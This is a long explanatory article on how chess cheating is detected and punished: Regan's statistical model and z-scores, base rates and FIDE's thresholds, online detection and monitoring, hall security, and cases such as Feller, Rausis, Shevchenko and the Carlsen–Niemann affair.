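Regan's method estimates how often an honest player of a given rating would have matched the engine in the positions that came up. It is based on a formula from *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) that gives every legal move a probability.

An engine first evaluates the legal moves in each position. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3, which took six to eight hours per game on one processor core. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Most players will find a move that is much better than the rest, but if five moves are about equally good, each should have about a 20% chance of being played, so even a strong player will often not choose the engine's move.

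The formula uses the gap between each move and the best one, scaled down when the position is one-sided. Regan and Haworth scaled the gaps this way, using a logarithm, because they found in more than 150,000 games that players' average error grew as the position became more one-sided. A move that loses one pawn from a level position has a scaled gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a player who is three pawns ahead gives one back, the scaled gap is ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29.

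The probability of each move is then

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

Here p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's best move, pᵢ is the probability of another move i, and δᵢ is that move's scaled gap. The probabilities in a position must add up to 1, which determines p₀. A move as good as the best has a gap of 0, so y is 1 and both moves are equally likely. As the gap grows, y falls towards 0 and the move quickly becomes improbable.

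The other two symbols describe the player. Regan and Haworth call s the sensitivity, and a lower s means the player notices smaller differences between moves. They call c the consistency, and a higher c means the player makes fewer large mistakes.

Suppose a level position has four legal moves, and the last three are worse than the best by 0.1, 0.5 and 2 pawns. With the values of s and c for a player rated 2400, the formula gives the best move a probability of 65%, the next two 31% and 4%, and the last almost zero. For a player rated 1600, the probabilities are 59%, 31%, 10% and 0.6%. The two players choose the best move almost equally often, but differ more in how often they make a real mistake.

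To find s and c for each level, Regan and Haworth took games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, such as 2400. Each level had between 5,000 and about 25,000 positions. They then searched for the values that best reproduced how often people had played the best move, the second-best move, and so on. The table shows some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009.

| Rating | s | c | Match rate from the formula | Actual match rate |
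|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% |

The match rate rises by only about 13 percentage points over 1,100 rating points. With a newer engine, Stockfish 16, the expected rate rises from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, according to *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), an article for tournament arbiters. By this measure, an amateur who matches the engine 60% of the time over many games is playing roughly like a world champion, even though 60% may not sound suspicious.

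### The z-score

For each position, the formula gives the probability p₀ that an honest player of that rating would choose the engine's first move. Adding these probabilities over all the analysed positions gives the expected number of matches, E. If M is the number of matches the player actually made, then

z = (M − E) / √(Σ p₀(1 − p₀))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far an honest player's total usually strays from E by chance. A position adds the most uncertainty when the best move has a 50% probability of being played, and a forced move adds none because everyone finds it.

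If an honest player has a 50% chance of matching the engine's move in each of 250 positions, about as many as nine games provide, the expected number of matches is 125 and the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.25), or 7.9. A player who made 150 matches would have a z-score of 25/7.9 = 3.16. Honest players would do this well about once in 1,270 such sets of games.

The same 150 matches out of 250 can give a different result if the positions change. Suppose that 50 of the moves were forced and that an honest player would find the best move in 37.5% of the other positions. The expected total is still 125, but the standard deviation falls to 6.8 and z rises to 3.65, which about one honest player in 7,600 would reach. If the best moves were easier to find throughout and the expected total were 140, z would be only 1.27, which about one honest player in ten would reach.

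The formula for z also assumes that moves are independent, like coin tosses. But a player who finds the right plan may match the engine several times in a row, so honest players' totals vary more than the formula predicts. If the true standard deviation in the example were a fifth larger, z would fall to 2.64 and the odds would be only about 1 in 240.

In *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*, a talk to FIDE's ethics commission, Regan (2017) explained that he widens the standard deviation for this reason. To check the result, he drew 10,000 random sets of nine games at each rating level from 1600 to 2700 and counted how often the totals fell inside the predicted range. The fit was close for ratings between 2300 and 2500. Outside that band, his ranges were wider than necessary, which protects honest players but makes cheating a little harder to detect.

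The current method combines three tests into one z-score. The first counts matches with the engine's first choice. The second also counts moves the engine rates as equally good, since about 8–10% of positions have more than one best move, according to *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*. The third measures the average scaled gap in evaluation between the player's moves and the engine's best moves, then compares it with the expected gap. It can therefore detect a player who rarely matches the engine exactly but makes very few serious mistakes.

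### A quick check before the full test

The full test takes hours per game, so Regan first runs a faster one on whole tournaments. It ignores the details of each position and compares a player's match rate and average error with those of other players of the same rating. He puts the result on a scale like the one for counting heads in 100 coin tosses, where 50 is the average and the standard deviation is 5. A score of 65 or higher should occur about once in 750 honest performances. Organisers can have the scores within an hour after the games end.

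The screening test helps arbiters decide whom to watch, and it can also clear players of suspicion. A player who checks an opponent's moves with an engine at home may count a match whenever the engine ranks the move first at any point in its search, or may select only the most suspicious part of the game. The screening test uses fixed engine settings and, by default, every move from 9 to 60. If the score is under 60, arbiters might dismiss a complaint unless there is more specific evidence.

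A high screening score does not justify an accusation, or even mean that the player did well. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s reached 75, five standard deviations above normal, while taking only four points from nine games. Regan writes that the full test most often shows that a player with a suspicious screening score faced clearer or more forcing positions than usual, and the z-score then often drops into the normal range.

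### Rare results among thousands of players

Odds of 1 in 1,270 apply to one honest player chosen in advance, so they don't prove cheating when many players are screened. If 1,600 honest players each play nine games, about one of them will reach a z-score of 3.16 by luck. Regan calls this Littlewood's law, after the mathematician John Littlewood. In his 2017 talk, Regan counted about 35,000 performances a year by individual players in the tournaments he screened, and by 2025 the number in FIDE prize events was approaching 100,000. Honest players alone would produce about 28 results at that level a year with the 2017 count, and nearly 80 with the 2025 count.

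At a tournament in Paris in 2010, 71% of the analysed moves by Sebastien Feller, a French grandmaster, matched those of the engine Rybka. His z-score was 3.25, which has about a 1 in 1,733 probability of being reached or exceeded by chance. Regan compared this with more than 5,000 performances in open tournaments and found that nobody else had reached 70%. That comparison made the odds easier to believe, but with so many players, a z-score of 3.25 could still be luck. Feller denied cheating, but his accomplice confessed, according to Time, and that confession was much stronger evidence than the z-score.

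The chance that a player with a high z-score cheated also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that one player in 1,000 cheats and that half of the cheaters reach a z-score of 3.16. Among a million players, 500 cheaters reach that score. An honest player has a 1 in 1,270 chance of reaching it by luck, so about 787 of the 999,000 honest players do too. A player with that score therefore has about a 39% chance of being a cheater (500/1,287). Putting the chance of guilt at 1,269 in 1,270 confuses the probability that an honest player gets such a score with the probability that a player with such a score is honest.

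Regan estimates the cheating rate at about one in 10,000 in over-the-board chess, perhaps closer to one in 5,000, and near one in 50 online. The table applies the same calculation to different cheating rates and z-scores, again assuming that half of all cheats reach the given z-score.

| Share of players who cheat | z of 3.16 | z of 4.25 | z of 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 82% | 99.4% |
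| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 93% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A z-score of 3.16 is weak evidence in a tournament hall and fairly strong evidence online, although the moves are equally unlikely in both cases. The figures for a z-score of 5.00 are probably too high, because few cheats would play well enough for long enough to reach it. If only one cheat in 100 did, and one player in 10,000 cheated, a player with that score would have about a 78% chance of being guilty. Nobody knows the true share, because it depends on uncaught cheats.

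### The scores FIDE requires

Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a player is presumed to have cheated, even without other evidence, if their z-score is above 5.00 over the board or 4.25 online. An honest player would exceed 5.00 about once in 3.5 million performances and 4.25 about once in almost 100,000. If disciplinary proceedings follow, the player has to rebut the presumption. FIDE (2022) set the same thresholds.

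FIDE chose these thresholds to meet the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard of "comfortable satisfaction", which FIDE takes to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence in chess cases. For online play, FIDE puts the odds against an honest explanation at about 1,000 to 1. That agrees with the table, where a z-score of 4.25 and a cheating rate of one in 50 give 99.9%. For over-the-board play, the table gives 99.4%, which is lower but still within FIDE's range.

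FIDE allows a z-score of 2.50 or more as supporting evidence when there is other evidence of cheating, such as a phone in the player's pocket. About one honest player in 160 would reach that score, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But if the other evidence already suggests a 30% chance that the player cheated, and half of cheats reach 2.50, the score raises the probability to about 97%. Feller's z-score of 3.25 would count only as supporting evidence under these rules.

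This calculation works only if the other evidence is independent of the good result. Regan warned the ethics commission that many people carry phones or leave the board after every move to smoke. An arbiter who starts watching a player because that player is winning will probably notice some such habit. The habit is then much weaker evidence than it appears, since the arbiter noticed it only because of the player's moves.

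### Honest players who look like engines

In *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess* (2015), David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro of the University of Kent examined a large collection of games in which cheating was very unlikely, looking for those that an analyst could easily misjudge. They concluded that there was a serious risk of many false positives, and that the moves of a single game were generally unsafe as evidence of cheating.

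The University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser* describes two measures similar to the usual ones, the share of moves with the same evaluation as the engine's best move and the average centipawn loss. Both left out known opening theory. The values changed with the engine's search depth, and they could also change between identical runs if the engine used several processor threads, because the timing of the threads affects which positions the engine searches. Two analysts can therefore get different match rates from the same game.

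A single game also has too few positions to distinguish engine help from chance reliably. An honest player who is expected to match the engine half the time has a 1-in-1,270 chance of matching it in at least 60% of 250 positions. In one game with 28 analysed positions, the same player will match it in 17 or more, also about 60%, roughly one time in six.

These problems affect Regan's method less than they affect an accuser counting matches at home. His model allows for forced moves, he uses fixed engine settings, and he can repeat the test with different engines. He said in 2017 that Barnes and Hernandez-Castro seemed to think, wrongly, that he ranked all players and based each one's z-score on their place in the list, which would always make somebody look guilty. He nevertheless adopted the test for equally good moves on their recommendation. FIDE's rules still allow a presumption of cheating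 from a single game if the z-score is high enough.

Home preparation is a harder problem. Regan excludes opening moves that players rated 2300 or higher have already played, but a grandmaster who has prepared a new line can still match the engine for several moves without any help during the game. Regan lists this among the reasonable defences a player might raise, along with a style that is more tactical or more positional than average.

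The model also needs an accurate rating. Regan and Haworth found nearly the same values of s in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and 2006 to 2009, so a given rating meant about the same quality of play in all three periods. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's study of draws suggested that players with the same rating may now be stronger. If so, many honest players would match the engine more often than a model fitted to older games predicts, especially children who improve faster than their ratings. In 2017 Regan allowed for this by using a player's rating after the tournament and adding 25 points, a small margin for a child who has improved by 200. Refitting the model to recent games would correct the average error but not a particular child's outdated rating.

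### What a few engine moves are worth

All of Regan's tests look for a total that is too high, so they work best on players who use an engine often. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, estimated how much a player could gain from using one rarely. Keren had two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, play each other. A much stronger copy followed the game and could replace a small number of White's moves with its own.

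White averaged 0.51 points per game without help, 0.71 with one engine move at a well-chosen moment, and 0.82 with two. By the Elo formula, these gains correspond to about 145 and 255 rating points. One engine move at a random moment made almost no difference. Each average comes from a million games, so luck has almost no effect on it.

People would probably gain less from engine help than weakened engines do, because weakened engines are better at winning from a good position. Keren therefore treats his figures as an approximate upper limit. He compared how often the engines and Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 turned similar advantages into points. The difference was about 0.08, which lowers the estimated score with one engine move to about 0.63, still worth around 85 rating points. Both estimates are for club-level play, and he has not tested human players directly. A top grandmaster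 makes fewer large mistakes for an engine to prevent, but a smaller gain can still decide an elite tournament.

One or two additional good moves in a game are hard to detect from a z-score, because an honest player's total number of good moves varies by more than that from game to game. Any method that uses only totals has this limit. A low z-score therefore can't show that a player was honest, although accused players cite one in their defence.

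### Using the order of the moves

In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026), statisticians at the University of Chicago, tried to detect selective engine help from when good moves occur. They assume that an honest player usually plays worse as positions become harder. Somebody who consults an engine at difficult moments may play unusually well just after the difficulty rises.

One test plots each game as a path, with the difficulty of the position on one axis and the quality of the moves on the other. In honest play, the path should wander without consistently circling in one direction. If good moves repeatedly follow hard positions, the path tends to circle one way. The test measures the area the path encloses, counting loops in one direction as positive and in the other as negative, so honest games should average about zero.

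To show what this adds, Turk and Polson simulated games by a very strong honest player and then reassigned the good moves to the hardest positions. The match rate stayed at 47.2% and the average centipawn loss at 4.27, so the Regan z-score did not change and could not be used to distinguish the altered games from the originals. The new test scored an altered game as more suspicious than an honest one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

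The new test was much weaker against a simulated cheat who took a little help on every move, while Regan's totals detected this cheat easily. Combining the two methods worked well against both kinds of cheat. This seems the most useful result, because it suggests that the order of moves should supplement the totals, not replace them.

If officials run an ordinary test after every round, an honest player gets a new chance to look suspicious each time. Turk and Polson address this with a running score that starts at 1 and rises or falls after each game. For an honest player, each game multiplies the score by at most 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often officials check. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, none of the 400 honest players reached 100, while 98% of players who relied heavily on an engine did, typically after about 14 games.

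However, the 1% limit applies to one player. If 1,600 honest players each have a separate score, up to 16 could still be expected to reach 100. Turk and Polson say that averaging the scores keeps the overall error rate under control, but the average mainly shows whether somebody in the group cheated, not who. Their method therefore handles repeated checks better than it handles many players, and base rates matter just as much as before.

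A larger weakness is that all the players were simulated. Turk and Polson wrote the difference between honest and assisted play into the simulation, so the results show that the test can find this pattern, but not that real cheats produce it. Honest players may produce a similar pattern, because people concentrate and take more time when they see that a position is critical. The test never flagged a simulated player based on Hikaru Nakamura's level of play, over runs as long as the winning streak that brought suspicion on him, but because that player was simulated too, the result is weak evidence about Nakamura himself. Turk and Polson acknowledge that the test has almost no power to detect subtle help, that a player who passes it may still have cheated, and that human judges should treat it as one piece of evidence. They propose trying it on public games, with some games known to be engine-assisted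 mixed in.

### What websites can add

Chess sites have hundreds or thousands of games from many accounts, far more than nine. A consistent difference from the expected match rate becomes clearer as the number of positions grows. A match rate ten percentage points above expectation gave a z-score of 3.16 in the example with 250 positions, but would give 10 over 2,500 positions. A given score is also stronger evidence of cheating online, because cheating is more common there.

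A site can also compare a player's recent games with their earlier ones. A sudden jump in accuracy is more suspicious than consistently strong play, although a break, a coach or a different time limit can also cause one. Sites need their own baselines because their ratings differ from FIDE's, as Nakamura's ratings show, and because players make more mistakes in fast games. A model fitted to classical chess would therefore give the wrong expected match rate.

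Move times are also evidence, because the server records how long a player spends on every move. People usually recapture a piece at once and slow down for hard choices. A player who takes about as long over an obvious move as over a difficult one may be copying positions into another program. A slow connection or distractions at home can also produce odd timings, so a pattern over many games is stronger evidence than a single strange pause.

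Chess sites can also detect through the browser when a player leaves the game window. Lichess records how many of a player's moves follow such an absence. If someone leaves once and then makes an ordinary move, they were most likely checking a message or an email. If a player's good moves regularly follow absences and the bad ones do not, the pattern is much less likely to be chance. A record with no absences is only weak evidence of fair play, because the player could be using an engine on another device.

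Chess.com keeps most of its detection system secret to avoid helping people evade it. According to the University of Oxford's *Chess*, the company says that a statistical model at the system's core estimates how likely a person is to match an engine's top choices, and whether the play surpasses that of some of the greatest players known to have played fairly. This sounds similar to Regan's approach, but outsiders cannot check how the company calculates the probabilities or how often it is wrong about honest players.

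Lichess publishes its software, including its main detection tools. One of them, Irwin, is a neural network trained on games by players whom moderators had already judged. It assesses both the moves and the time spent on them. Another, Kaladin, uses statistics that Lichess collects over many of a player's games to find the more obvious cheats. The tools help human moderators, who can also read reports from other players.

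If moderators wrongly marked some strong players as cheats, a network trained on their decisions will tend to repeat the mistake, and publishing its code doesn't fix this. The network also learns mostly from cheats who were easy to catch, so a good score on past cases may not show that it can catch careful ones. A better test would use games in which researchers had secretly assigned some volunteers an engine, because the researchers would then know for certain who had help. Running the test on a private copy of a site would avoid cheating real opponents.

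## Rules, searches and bans: how chess enforces the prohibition

Tests that analyse a player's moves work best against players who use an engine often, so organisers also try to keep engines out of reach. In a tournament hall, they ban devices, search players and control who can follow the games live. Online, they have to monitor players through the players' own computers. Officials punish cheats in both settings, but on very different evidence.

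### Phones in the playing hall

*Article 11* of FIDE's Laws of Chess bars players from having any electronic device in the playing venue during a game unless the arbiter has approved it. The venue includes the toilets, the refreshment area and the smoking area. An event may let players keep a device in a bag if it is completely switched off, but the bag must stay where the arbiter agrees, and neither player may use the bag without permission. A player who evidently has a device on their person loses the game, unless the event has set a milder penalty.

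The arbiter does not have to show that the player used the device. This makes the rule easy to apply, and an honest but forgetful player loses only one game. FIDE's Fair Play Regulations list bringing a phone into the hall and refusing a search as violations separate from cheating.

The rule used to be stricter. Under the version that took effect in 2014, which The Mary Sue's *Gamechanger* reproduced, anyone who brought a phone into the venue lost the game. Few people travel to a tournament without a phone, and FIDE's *Changes of the article 11.3.b. of the Laws of Chess* shows that by August it had narrowed the ban to devices on the player's person and let events allow them in bags. FIDE's own anti-cheating committee had requested the change. The Vegas Chess Festival's *Electronic Devices Policy*, a typical result, requires players to keep phones in a bag that stays at the table and to turn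 them off, not set them to silent or airplane mode.

Arbiters can also inspect a player's clothes, bags or body, but the inspection must be private and done by someone of the same gender. Players need permission to leave the venue, and a player whose turn it is also needs permission to leave the area with the boards. Players who have finished their games count as spectators. These rules come from the 2023 Laws, which still applied in August 2026, when the FIDE Council sent a draft of new Laws to a working group (FIDE, 2026).

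### Scanners, delays and three levels of protection

How much checking a player meets depends on the event. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) sorts tournaments into three levels.

| Level | Typical events | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | FIDE world events, major continental championships, prize funds above €100,000 | A fair-play team with no other duties, a scanning booth, separate areas for spectators, random and post-game checks |
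| Increased | National championships, events where players can earn grandmaster titles, prize funds of €15,000 or more | A fair-play specialist, monitored toilets and refreshment areas, random checks where reasonable |
| Standard | All other FIDE-rated events | One person in charge, who may also be an arbiter, and at least one device from FIDE's list |

FIDE's list of devices includes walk-through metal detectors, thermal cameras and non-linear scanners, which find electronic parts even in a switched-off device. It also includes magnets and phone apps that detect signals, so a small club event can meet the standard level very cheaply.

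Enforcement at the top level takes many more people. At some world events FIDE wants one specialist for every 50 players. For larger fields it adds local volunteers, so a tournament with 500 players needs a team of ten. Mixed events need both men and women on the team to carry out searches.

For now, FIDE requires these measures only at its world events and events that receive FIDE money. Elsewhere, most of them are only recommended. FIDE's earlier rules made them compulsory at all three levels, which was probably more than small organisers could manage.

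Even at top events, officials check only some players during a round. At the 2016 Olympiad, the world team championship, arbiters planned to scan 30 to 40 players a round for five to ten seconds each, according to Chess Daily News' *42nd World Chess Olympiad*. About 1,250 people played in each round. If players were chosen at random, someone who played all 11 rounds had roughly a one-in-four chance of being scanned at least once. These checks may deter a player who would need to carry a device every day, but they would often miss someone who carried one only once.

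Checks have since become more thorough. *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) tells amateur players to expect a scan before the round and perhaps others during and after it, each usually lasting no more than 30 seconds. At the 2024 Olympiad, officials avoided scanning players who were short of time, and a player taken aside for a thorough search could ask for a witness, according to FIDE's *Fair Play General Provisions Chess Olympiad 2024* (2024). A player who refused could forfeit the game. Organisers of the 2022 world championship in Chess960 went further by having a doctor look for transmitters in players' ears, DW reported.

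Official broadcasts now usually run 15 minutes behind the games. By the time a helper watching the broadcast sees a position, the player has probably moved, so the help is nearly useless in rapid chess. The delay protects less in classical chess, where a player can think for longer than 15 minutes over one move. It doesn't stop a helper in the hall, so organisers also keep spectators and players apart.

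According to The Bridge (2025), officials at the 2025 World Cup ran every game through Regan's software and watched a player more closely if their moves suggested a rating far above their real one.

### From a complaint to a ban

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a written complaint on a set form. A complaint filed after the tournament must explain why the complainant did not raise the matter earlier. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the accused playing better than their rating. This rule is a little inconsistent with the z-score, which also compares play with rating, but a disappointed opponent is usually judging one game by eye.

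An investigating panel of up to three members collects the evidence and can ask grandmasters for an opinion. Unless the panel unanimously dismisses the case, the accused gets written notice and may respond. The Fair Play Commission then votes on whether to send the case to the separate Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, which decides guilt. Proceedings stay confidential until the investigation ends. FIDE has five years to act on a game played in person and one year from the last round to act on an online event.

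A z-score above the threshold creates a presumption of guilt, which is hard to rebut because a player who had no help can hardly prove it. Online, FIDE may find a "suspected fair play violation" based on video, expert opinion and the circumstances, even when the statistics fall short.

National federations handle most cases from ordinary tournaments, and their bans normally apply only in their own country. A federation can ask FIDE to adopt a ban only if it lasts at least 12 months, so a player with a shorter ban may be free to enter tournaments abroad.

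In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* (2025), Malcolm Pein, an English chess writer and organiser, objected to the commission's "sweeping powers" beyond those of the arbiters. Under the rules, arbiters make the final decision during a game. At the 2024 Olympiad, the chief fair-play officer reported a player who refused a search, and the chief arbiter imposed the forfeit. But an arbiter who overrules a specialist takes a risk, so the specialists probably have more influence than the rules give them. Pein later had a political stake too, as he ran on a losing ticket in the 2026 FIDE election.

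### What caught Feller, Rausis and Shevchenko

The best-known proven case from the early smartphone era is that of Sébastien Feller, who played for France at the 2010 Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia. His accomplices were Cyril Marzolo, a strong player at home in France, and Arnaud Hauchard, the team's captain, who was in the hall. An official of the French federation uncovered the scheme after seeing a suspicious text message on Marzolo's phone. The phone records showed many more messages sent during the games, and Marzolo confessed. In 2012 FIDE's ethics commission banned Feller for two years and nine months, Hauchard for three years and Marzolo for eighteen months. Regan's analysis of Feller's moves supported the charge but was too weak to prove it.

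FIDE now tells organisers of team events to take extra measures against contact between captains and players. A delayed broadcast would also have made Marzolo's part much harder.

Igors Rausis, a Latvian grandmaster in his late fifties, had raised his rating to almost 2700, at an age when nearly all players decline. FIDE's fair-play officials had already been following him for some time, partly because of Regan's figures, when someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle at an open tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019. He admitted using the phone, and FIDE took away his grandmaster title and banned him for six years.

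At the Spanish team championship in October 2024, opponents noticed that Kirill Shevchenko, a Ukrainian-born grandmaster who played for Romania, was often away from the board. Officials found a phone in a toilet cubicle with a handwritten note asking people to leave it alone, and judged that the handwriting matched his. The organisers expelled him. FIDE's first-instance ethics chamber later found him guilty and banned him for three years, one of them suspended.

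Physical evidence decided all three cases, and in two of them the player or a helper confessed. Statistics gave officials a reason to watch Rausis and later supported the case against Feller. These cases can't show how well either method works in general, because the cheats caught in the hall may be the careless ones. If a player never leaves a phone behind, officials can prove cheating only if the z-score passes 5.00, which takes sustained and heavy use of an engine.

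### How many people cheat online

Chess.com closes more than 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. The site says this is 0.3% of its monthly active users, which implies a total of about 33 million. A few of the closed accounts belonged to grandmasters, according to Keren.

Thirty people work on fair play there. If they reviewed every closure and did nothing else, each would have less than three minutes per account, so software must be making most of the decisions. Outsiders cannot check the actual error rate, but if one closure in 100 were a mistake, the site would be closing the accounts of about 1,000 honest players a month.

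Closures are also a poor measure of how many people cheat. The count leaves out undetected cheats, includes people twice if they open a new account and are caught again, and rises whenever detection improves. Around 2020, Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheated. Today that would be about 350,000 of its 252 million members, and at the current rate the site closes that many accounts in three and a half months. Either the estimate was too low, cheating has become more common, or many of the closed accounts belong to people who were banned before and opened new ones.

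Regan's rough figure for online chess, one player in 50, is much higher. Applied to 33 million monthly users, it gives about 670,000 cheats, and Chess.com would be closing the accounts of about one in seven of them each month. But Regan's figure comes from his work on competitive events, while most people on the site play casual games with just rating points at stake, so the comparison gives only a sense of how far apart the estimates are. Quillette's *The Chess Cheating Epidemic* (2025), an account from inside Chess.com, puts the number of people cheating every day in the thousands. That fits the closure figures, which come to over 3,000 a day.

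The independent study people usually cite is *Online Cheating amid COVID-19* (2021), by the economists Eren Bilen and Alexander Matros. They mainly studied a university exam that had moved online, looking for signs of cheating in students' answer times, and used online chess as a parallel. Their paper is therefore evidence that unsupervised people cheat when help is close at hand, but it does not show how many chess players cheat. They proposed letting students choose whether to be recorded by a camera. Those who agreed could use the recording to defend themselves, while those who refused would have to accept the instructor's judgement.

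An anonymous survey could give a better estimate of how many players cheat. In one standard design, each player secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers honestly on tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is an admission, but if 53% of players say yes, about 6% have cheated. Players might still lie or misunderstand the instructions, and the coin flips add random error, so the survey needs thousands of answers. Unlike the number of closed accounts, though, the result would not depend on how well a site detects cheating.

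### Proctor and the return to physical venues

Chess.com requires players in prize events with titled players to run Proctor, its own program that monitors their computer and camera during games, rather than offering the choice that Bilen and Matros suggested. In March 2026 the company said that Proctor had "significantly reduced cheating" (*State of Chess*), but gave no figure. Fewer detected cases could mean that fewer people cheat, that the remaining cheats are more careful, or that some players stopped entering. Chess.com could distinguish between these explanations by publishing how players' accuracy changed, especially among those who played both before and after Proctor became compulsory.

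Players under the same monitoring can be punished for a bad connection. The American grandmaster Fabiano Caruana and the Indian grandmaster Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly about receiving no points for a round in the Chess.com Open. The site gave these zero-point byes to players who disconnected or left the tournament, even if they had only closed the browser. Chess.com said that this affected very few players, and then changed the rule so that it pairs disconnected players in the next round. Some players also blamed Proctor for lag that made them lose games on time. Danny Rensch, the company's chief chess officer, replied that the player's connection or device was often at fault.

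FIDE draws a similar line in its own online events. Officials can penalise a player for losing the connection or playing with the camera or screen-sharing off, but these lapses do not by themselves lead to a presumption of cheating. If they did, any player with poor internet would risk a ban. Penalties are still useful because a player could otherwise avoid the camera and blame the connection.

Chess.com now holds its most important matches in person. The last two Speed Chess Championship finals took place in Paris and London, where officials could watch the players. The London final sold out, which suggests that a secure venue can also be good business. But players still reach these finals through online events. The Chess.com Open, which decides up to three places at the 2026 Esports World Cup, began with online qualifiers, so a cheater could take an honest player's place before anyone is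 searched.

### Identity checks

Timur Turlov, FIDE's new president, proposed facial recognition for online chess during an election debate in September 2026. He founded the financial company Freedom Holding, which ChessBase's *Turlov* (2026) describes as FIDE's principal sponsor. His model was Kazakhstan, where people can open a bank account by taking a selfie. According to World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating*, he wanted each person to have one account for competitive play. FIDE already has pictures of professionals, so for them the check would also confirm who is at the keyboard. He also suggested that FIDE develop AI-based detection, perhaps with the chess sites, and accepted that no system would end cheating.

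By early December there was no public sign that FIDE had adopted the plan.

Facial recognition would make it harder for a strong player to take a weaker one's place or for a banned player to return under a new name. Keeping banned players out would make account closures more effective, since closing an account does little if its owner can open another in five minutes. A player who passed the check could still consult an engine.

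Bans also apply only within the organisation that issues them. A site can close a player's account while the player continues to compete in person, since FIDE's online jurisdiction covers only its own official events. FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) added a power to monitor private online events with prize money or top players, which is much weaker than a power to punish. ChessBase's *The Chess Passport Is Here* describes a proposed digital identity that would tell organisers whether any platform had banned the holder for cheating, while keeping other data private. This would help organisers avoid known cheats, but it would also spread one site's mistakes to every other event, and players would have little chance of correcting them if that site kept its evidence secret.

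### What enforcement costs, and who pays

In an address on anti-cheating policies, FIDE's then president called computer-assisted cheating "a real plague" but also said that the number of suspicious cases was fairly low. Both statements can be true if a few cases are enough to make players distrust one another. But with few suspicious cases, heavy checks are hard to justify by the number of cheats they catch.

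Regan estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 over-the-board players cheats. At that rate, tournaments of 500 players would have roughly one cheat in every ten to twenty events. If each event had a fair-play team of ten working for nine days, that would be 900 to 1,800 working days for each cheat present, and the team might still miss that person. This calculation leaves out deterrence. Cheating may be rare over the board because players expect searches, and it is certainly far more common online, where nobody can search them. Measuring the effect of searches would require relaxing them at random in some events and comparing the results, which no organiser has much reason to try.

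Anti-cheating measures benefit amateurs less than professionals, who give up some privacy but protect their living. The amateurs at the 2025 world championship had little money at stake but still faced queues for the scanner, possible checks afterwards and a ban on talking to the public during their games. People who need an electronic medical device also have to ask the arbiter to approve it. Home monitoring is even more intrusive, because the camera shows the player's room and may film other people in it. So far chess sites have used it mainly for prize events, and the millions of other players accept a weaker guarantee that their opponents aren't cheating.

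Ordinary tournaments mostly trust their players. That seems reasonable for a weekend event with a small prize, but results in these tournaments can also help a player enter stronger ones. Players earn rating points in standard events and grandmaster titles in events where FIDE mostly just recommends its increased protection, and both lead to invitations to higher-level events. Rausis was caught at an open tournament after years of gaining rating points.

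In ChessTech's *Trust Was Yesterday*, the FIDE fair-play official Yuri Garrett predicted that organisers who neglected the problem would be "punished by the market". If he is right, players will eventually avoid poorly policed events, and FIDE won't need to make every measure compulsory. There is little sign of this yet, because tournament chess has grown since the pandemic even though most events have only light checks. Most amateurs probably care more about a short journey and a suitable weekend than about whether an event uses metal detectors.

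## Accusations without proof and what they cost

A player who reports a suspicion may hear nothing for months, because FIDE's investigations are confidential and Chess.com rarely explains in public why it closed a professional's account. Two world champions lost patience with this and made their suspicions public, Magnus Carlsen about one opponent in 2022 and Vladimir Kramnik about many from 2023. Neither proved that anyone had cheated in the games he complained about.

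### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022 Carlsen lost with the white pieces to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, in the third round of the Sinquefield Cup, an elite classical tournament in St Louis. Niemann had joined late as a replacement and had the lowest rating in the field, 2688 to Carlsen's 2861. His expected score under the Elo formula was about 0.27, so his win was an upset but not astonishing.

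Carlsen withdrew the next day. He gave no reason, but he posted a clip of the football manager José Mourinho saying that he would be in big trouble if he spoke. Most people took it as an accusation of cheating. The organisers put a 15-minute delay on the broadcast and checked players more thoroughly. Because Carlsen had played only three of his nine games, they also removed his results from the standings, so Niemann's win no longer counted there.

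Two days after the game, Niemann said in an interview that he had used an engine online when he was 12 and again when he was 16, but never over the board. Chess.com, which had closed his account after Carlsen's withdrawal, replied that he had understated the amount and seriousness of his cheating. On 19 September, Carlsen resigned an online tournament game against Niemann after making one move. A week later, Carlsen said in a statement that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. He also called Niemann's over-the-board progress unusual and said that in St Louis Niemann had not seemed tense or fully focused in critical positions.

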